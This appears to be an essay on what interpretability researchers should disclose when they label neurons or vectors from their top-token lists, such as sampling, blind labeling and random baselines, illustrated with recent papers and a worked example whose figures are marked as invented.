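A reader who sees five tokens and the name "breakfast" can't tell whether the author read the token lists for ten value vectors or all 36,864, or whether the sixth token was *waffles* or *steel*. The author knows both facts and could report them in two sentences. Most checks on a label take as little space to report once someone has done them, and each lets the reader look for a particular mistake.

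| What to report | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| How many components the author examined | Striking lists that a large search would turn up by accident |
| How the author chose the ones on display | Examples picked for their tokens |
| A random sample of lists beside the chosen ones | Examples much cleaner than the typical component |
| Whole lists, with fragments and misfits left in | Tokens dropped because they spoiled the theme |
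| Both ends of the ranking | A choice of the better end, or a neuron that mostly promotes the other one |
| List length, layer and preprocessing | A theme that appears only with one cutoff or one way of projecting |
| The labeling rule, and when the author fixed it | A threshold or category fitted to the results |
| Who labeled the lists, and whether they were blind | Labels shaped by expectation |
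| Agreement before any discussion | Names that depend on the labeler |
| Results for random vectors under the same rule | Themes that come from chance or from the vocabulary |
| Results of a test on unseen evidence | A name that fits only the tokens that suggested it |
| A file with every list and label | Mistakes that the author didn't think to look for |

An author who reports a random sample of 20 neurons may have drawn several samples and picked one. Selecting neurons by a simple fixed rule can remove that doubt. Neurons have no meaningful order within a layer, so an author can take the first two from each of GPT-2's 12 layers, which gives a sample of 24 that anyone can check. Singular vectors are ordered by singular value, so it works better to take them at a fixed interval, such as every fiftieth of the 1,024 in one of GPT-2 medium's feed-forward matrices.

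The sample also lets authors replace a vague admission with a number. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split attention heads and feed-forward layers into singular directions in *Beyond Components*, and say in their abstract that some of these directions "remain challenging to interpret fully". With a count, readers would know whether "some" means a tenth of them or nine tenths.

Preprocessing is easy to describe ambiguously. In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues projected twelve emotion vectors from the model Claude and listed the five most promoted and five most suppressed tokens for each. They described this as measuring each vector's direct effects on the output scores "through the unembed", meaning the output embedding matrix. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) repeated the experiment on Google's Gemma and interpreted the phrase as multiplying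 the vector by the matrix with no other step. A formula and a note about layer normalization in the original paper would have made this guess unnecessary.

Their results also show why fragments should stay in the lists. The top five tokens for "proud" are *proud, proudly, prou, proudest, beaming*, and the list for "loving" has a rare Chinese character after *goofy* and *tenderness*. The replicators point out that a list of only complete English words would be more surprising than this mixture, because the scores rank a vocabulary full of fragments, emoji and tokens from other languages. A reader who sees only whole English words across many lists should ask whether the author removed the other tokens.

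Printing the scores also helps, because readers can then see whether the tenth token scores nearly as high as the first or far lower. In an appendix, Miyashita gives each token's score as a percentage of the highest score in its list and omits tokens below 10%. Neuronpedia already routinely shows both ends of the ranking, with the most promoted tokens in blue and the most suppressed in red. *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on preventing language models from reproducing copyrighted text, reprints these displays for the features it uses.

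An author can show that the labeling rule came before the labels by putting it in a dated file in the code repository. A study that compares layers should use the same settings for all of them. *Beyond Linear Concepts* kept its clustering settings fixed across layers and models so that separate tuning couldn't create differences.

The labels, including the rejections, are the most important part to release, because readers with the model's weights and the code can recompute the token lists but not a person's decisions about them. For a closed model such as Claude, outsiders can't recompute the lists either. Researchers who replicated the Claude work in Gemma could show that its emotion vectors have similar lists, but they couldn't check the original lists.

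### Who has asked for reporting norms

The field has no accepted rule for what to report alongside a token list. So far there are complaints, some of them prominent, and a few proposals. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared guidelines for interpretability experiments in general, but acknowledge that the idea of a good standard is still taking shape and "lacks widespread agreement".

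The most prominent complaint comes from Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, including Mor Geva, the lead author of the 2022 annotation study. They write that conflating hypotheses with conclusions "has regrettably been commonplace" in the field. They treat a first description of a component as a hypothesis until someone has checked that it predicts the network's behavior. They also call evaluations on tasks that were not cherry-picked "relatively uncommon", although this remark is about the tasks researchers use to compare tools, not about which neurons they display. The concern is older than the review, which cites failed sanity checks from as early as 2018, including a 2020 paper by Leavitt and Morcos on making interpretability research falsifiable.

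*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another review, applies the complaint to single neurons: "Cherry-picked results are not enough to demonstrate the understanding of a neuron." A third review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), still lists cherry-picking among the field's problems, along with missing comparisons to baselines such as random activations, and calls for "established reporting practices".

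Lan and colleagues pair each common mistake with a remedy. For cherry-picking, the remedy is to "evaluate on random or full data slices and report negative cases". For missing sanity checks, it is to run the method on baselines that contain nothing to find and confirm that the results get worse. These are brief proposals. The paper's main aim is to create a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results, which could lead to more detailed guidelines.

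Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a disclosure rule for causal claims, modeled on econometrics. A paper should state in its abstract whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. The rule applies to token lists when an author moves from "this vector has food words at the top" to "this neuron makes the model write about food". One assumption behind the second claim is that later layers don't cancel what the neuron adds.

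Lin and Liu also checked current practice in ten papers that they chose deliberately, not at random. One coder found that none had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them partially. Two coders then independently rated 30 papers. They agreed moderately on what kind of claim each abstract made (kappa 0.56) but poorly on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions (0.26), partly because they differed over whether informal remarks about limitations counted. They saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so their ratings are weak evidence of what the full papers disclose. But their disagreement suggests that readers can find a disclosure more easily in a fixed place, such as the caption under a table of tokens, than scattered through a discussion.

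Other fields already have norms of this kind. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a 2001 standard for the minimum a biologist must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it. Microarray experiments measure the activity of many genes at once. In a similar standard for token lists, "random or full data slices" would mean a random sample of components, or all of them, and "negative cases" would mean the lists that had no theme.

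### What five recent papers disclosed

Current papers already follow parts of such a standard. Of the five compared here, four were hand-picked from the results of two keyword searches for papers since June 2025 that print top-token lists. The fifth was chosen because it prints many unreadable lists, so the five can show a range of practices but not how common each is.

The fifth paper, *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), studies how models follow formatting instructions. It computes a vector for each of six instructions, such as putting the answer in quotation marks, by averaging the difference the instruction makes to the residual stream. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) fine-tunes models to act safely or to take risks and projects vectors from them. The table covers what the papers report alongside their lists, and some may report more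 elsewhere.

| Paper | Which lists it shows | Tokens shown | How someone judged them | Comparison or negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Six instructions at fixed layers in three models | Top 10, fragments kept | Overall impression | Most lists described as hard to interpret |
| Avrahamy and colleagues | Selected examples, with rates from 100 random neurons per layer | Up to 5 in the examples, 50 for the labeler | Language model, then a test on new texts | Random baseline |
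| Miyashita | First 20 singular vectors of one model, in order | Top 15 with scores, fragments kept | Author's reading, helped by a similarity score | Lists without a clear theme left in |
| *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations* | Emotions taken from the earlier study | Top 5, fragments kept | Comparison with the emotion's name | Claude's lists for the same emotions |
| *Simple Mechanistic Explanations* | One list, with ratings for ten layers | Top 10 with scores | Token by token, for relation to risk or safety | Vectors for other tasks not interpretable |

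Sun and colleagues print 108 lists. At layer 3 of the smallest model, the list for the quotation instruction begins *nope, cca, arrange, positioned, rch*. At layer 20 it begins *quote, quotes, quote, quotation, quotations*. Printing only the second list would give a very different impression of the method.

They conclude that the projections offer "only limited interpretability", which suits their argument that the vectors are abstract control signals rather than leftovers of the prompt's wording. A reader can dispute this because the paper gives the complete lists. In the largest model, the layer-20 list for the instruction to write in capitals includes *capital, letters* and *upper*. Loose judgment can make components look less interpretable as well as more, and readers can catch either error when they have the complete lists.

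For individual neurons in later layers, the same paper shows word clouds and describes "highly recognizable, task-specific lexical patterns". A word cloud doesn't show token ranks, so readers can't check how many of a neuron's top ten tokens fit the pattern. The paper therefore gives much less evidence for the neurons it calls easy to read than for the vectors it calls hard to read.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations*, the researchers took the top ten tokens for the safety and risk vectors at each layer from 20 to 29, 200 tokens in all, and judged whether each related to safety or risk. The training task fixed the category in advance, so they couldn't fit a theme to the tokens afterwards. But they knew what they were looking for, which may have led them to accept borderline words. Their printed list includes *clarinet* in tenth place, and they say that the vectors for their other tasks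 don't appear interpretable.

Avrahamy and colleagues show how much reporting a control can change how a reader interprets a result. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of their channels passed the test of whether a description predicts what activates the neuron. The random baseline passed 17% to 25% of the time, although the 5% significance threshold might lead a reader to expect only about 5% of worthless descriptions to pass.

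### One claim written two ways

Suppose that a paper contains this sentence:

> Neuron 1742 in layer 9 encodes breakfast foods (top tokens: *toast, cereal, pancakes, bagel, coffee*).

A version that a reader could judge might look like this. All the figures in it are invented.

> Neuron 1742 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small promotes words for breakfast foods when its coefficient is positive (88% of activations). It has the clearest top-token list in a random sample of 120 neurons. Two labelers read the top and bottom 30 tokens of each neuron, mixed with lists from 120 random vectors, without knowing which were which. A list had a concept if at least ten tokens fit one description, counting spelling variants once, a rule fixed beforehand. Both labelers found a concept in the top lists of 42 neurons (35%) and 7 random vectors (6%), with a kappa of 0.58. For neuron 1742, 16 of the top 30 tokens fit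 "breakfast foods", and the other 14 include *Monday*, *erning* and *spoon*. The bottom 30 have no shared theme. In ranks 31 to 60, which the labelers hadn't seen, 9 of the 30 tokens fit, compared with 1 of 100 random tokens. Raising the coefficient increased the share of completions that mention a breakfast food from 2% to 17%. The same change to ten other neurons with clear lists never raised that share above 4%. The supplement has all lists and labels.

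The longer version replaces "encodes" with "promotes", which is what the evidence supports. It makes no claim about which texts activate the neuron. Readers can see from "clearest" that the author picked the example for its tokens, and the 35% shows what the author picked it from.

The figures could also have undermined the claim. If the labelers had found concepts in 40 of the random vectors, the 42 neurons would have been unremarkable, even though the short version would have listed the same five tokens. If the other ten neurons had also raised the share to 17%, the increase would have had little to do with breakfast.

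### Objections to reporting rules

All this can fit in a paper and its supplement. About half of the longer version describes the sample, the rule and the control, which a paper needs to do only once, however many neurons it names. The lists can go in the supplement, as Sun and colleagues' 108 lists do. A file with the top and bottom 30 tokens of every value vector in the smallest GPT-2 would contain about 2.2 million entries. With each token stored as a two-byte number, the file would be about 4.4 megabytes, smaller than many figures.

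Labeling is a more serious obstacle. Sharkey and colleagues say that the time and mental effort it takes have historically kept researchers from validating their hypotheses properly. A small check is still practical. One person could read the lists of 20 random neurons and 20 random vectors in 15 minutes at Millidge and Black's pace, or in just under six hours at the pace of the 2022 annotation study. If the labeler accepts ten of the neurons' lists and two of the vectors' lists, chance alone would produce a gap that large in the neurons' favor less than 1% of the time.

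Researchers who can't run a check can make a smaller claim. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) answers a similar objection, that few models come with the separately trained copies needed to test whether a finding generalizes. It replies that difficulty doesn't make a question less important, but also that not every study has to address every kind of generalization. Similarly, an author who hasn't labeled any random vectors can report how many lists received a name, but not how many of those names reflect something about the neurons.

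Rules can also give a false sense of rigor. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this danger and therefore want guidelines to set only minimum requirements and serve as "guides, not doctrines". A study could report every item in the table and still name its neurons badly, and a reviewer with a checklist might reject a good study over a missing kappa. Disclosures can also go unread in an appendix, but someone who only skims the figures will still see the words "selected examples" in a caption.

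The objection with the most force is that reporting rules could discourage people from posting early observations. Someone who notices an odd list on a Tuesday afternoon won't recruit two blind labelers before mentioning it, and the field would lose something if they kept quiet. Olah and Jermyn's defense of qualitative research applies here, and Lan and colleagues agree that it helps a new field to begin as "free-form and flexible". An exploratory post needs only enough for readers to know what kind of evidence they are looking at. With invented figures again, that could be:

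> These six lists are the clearest of about 300 from layers 8 to 11. Roughly one in three of those 300 had any theme. Each list shows the top ten tokens, unedited, from the positive end only. The labels are untested guesses.

This takes a minute to write and needs no extra labeling, though the author has to keep a rough count while reading. It also helps anyone who wants to follow up on the post, because they know where the author looked and that the bottom of each ranking is still unread.
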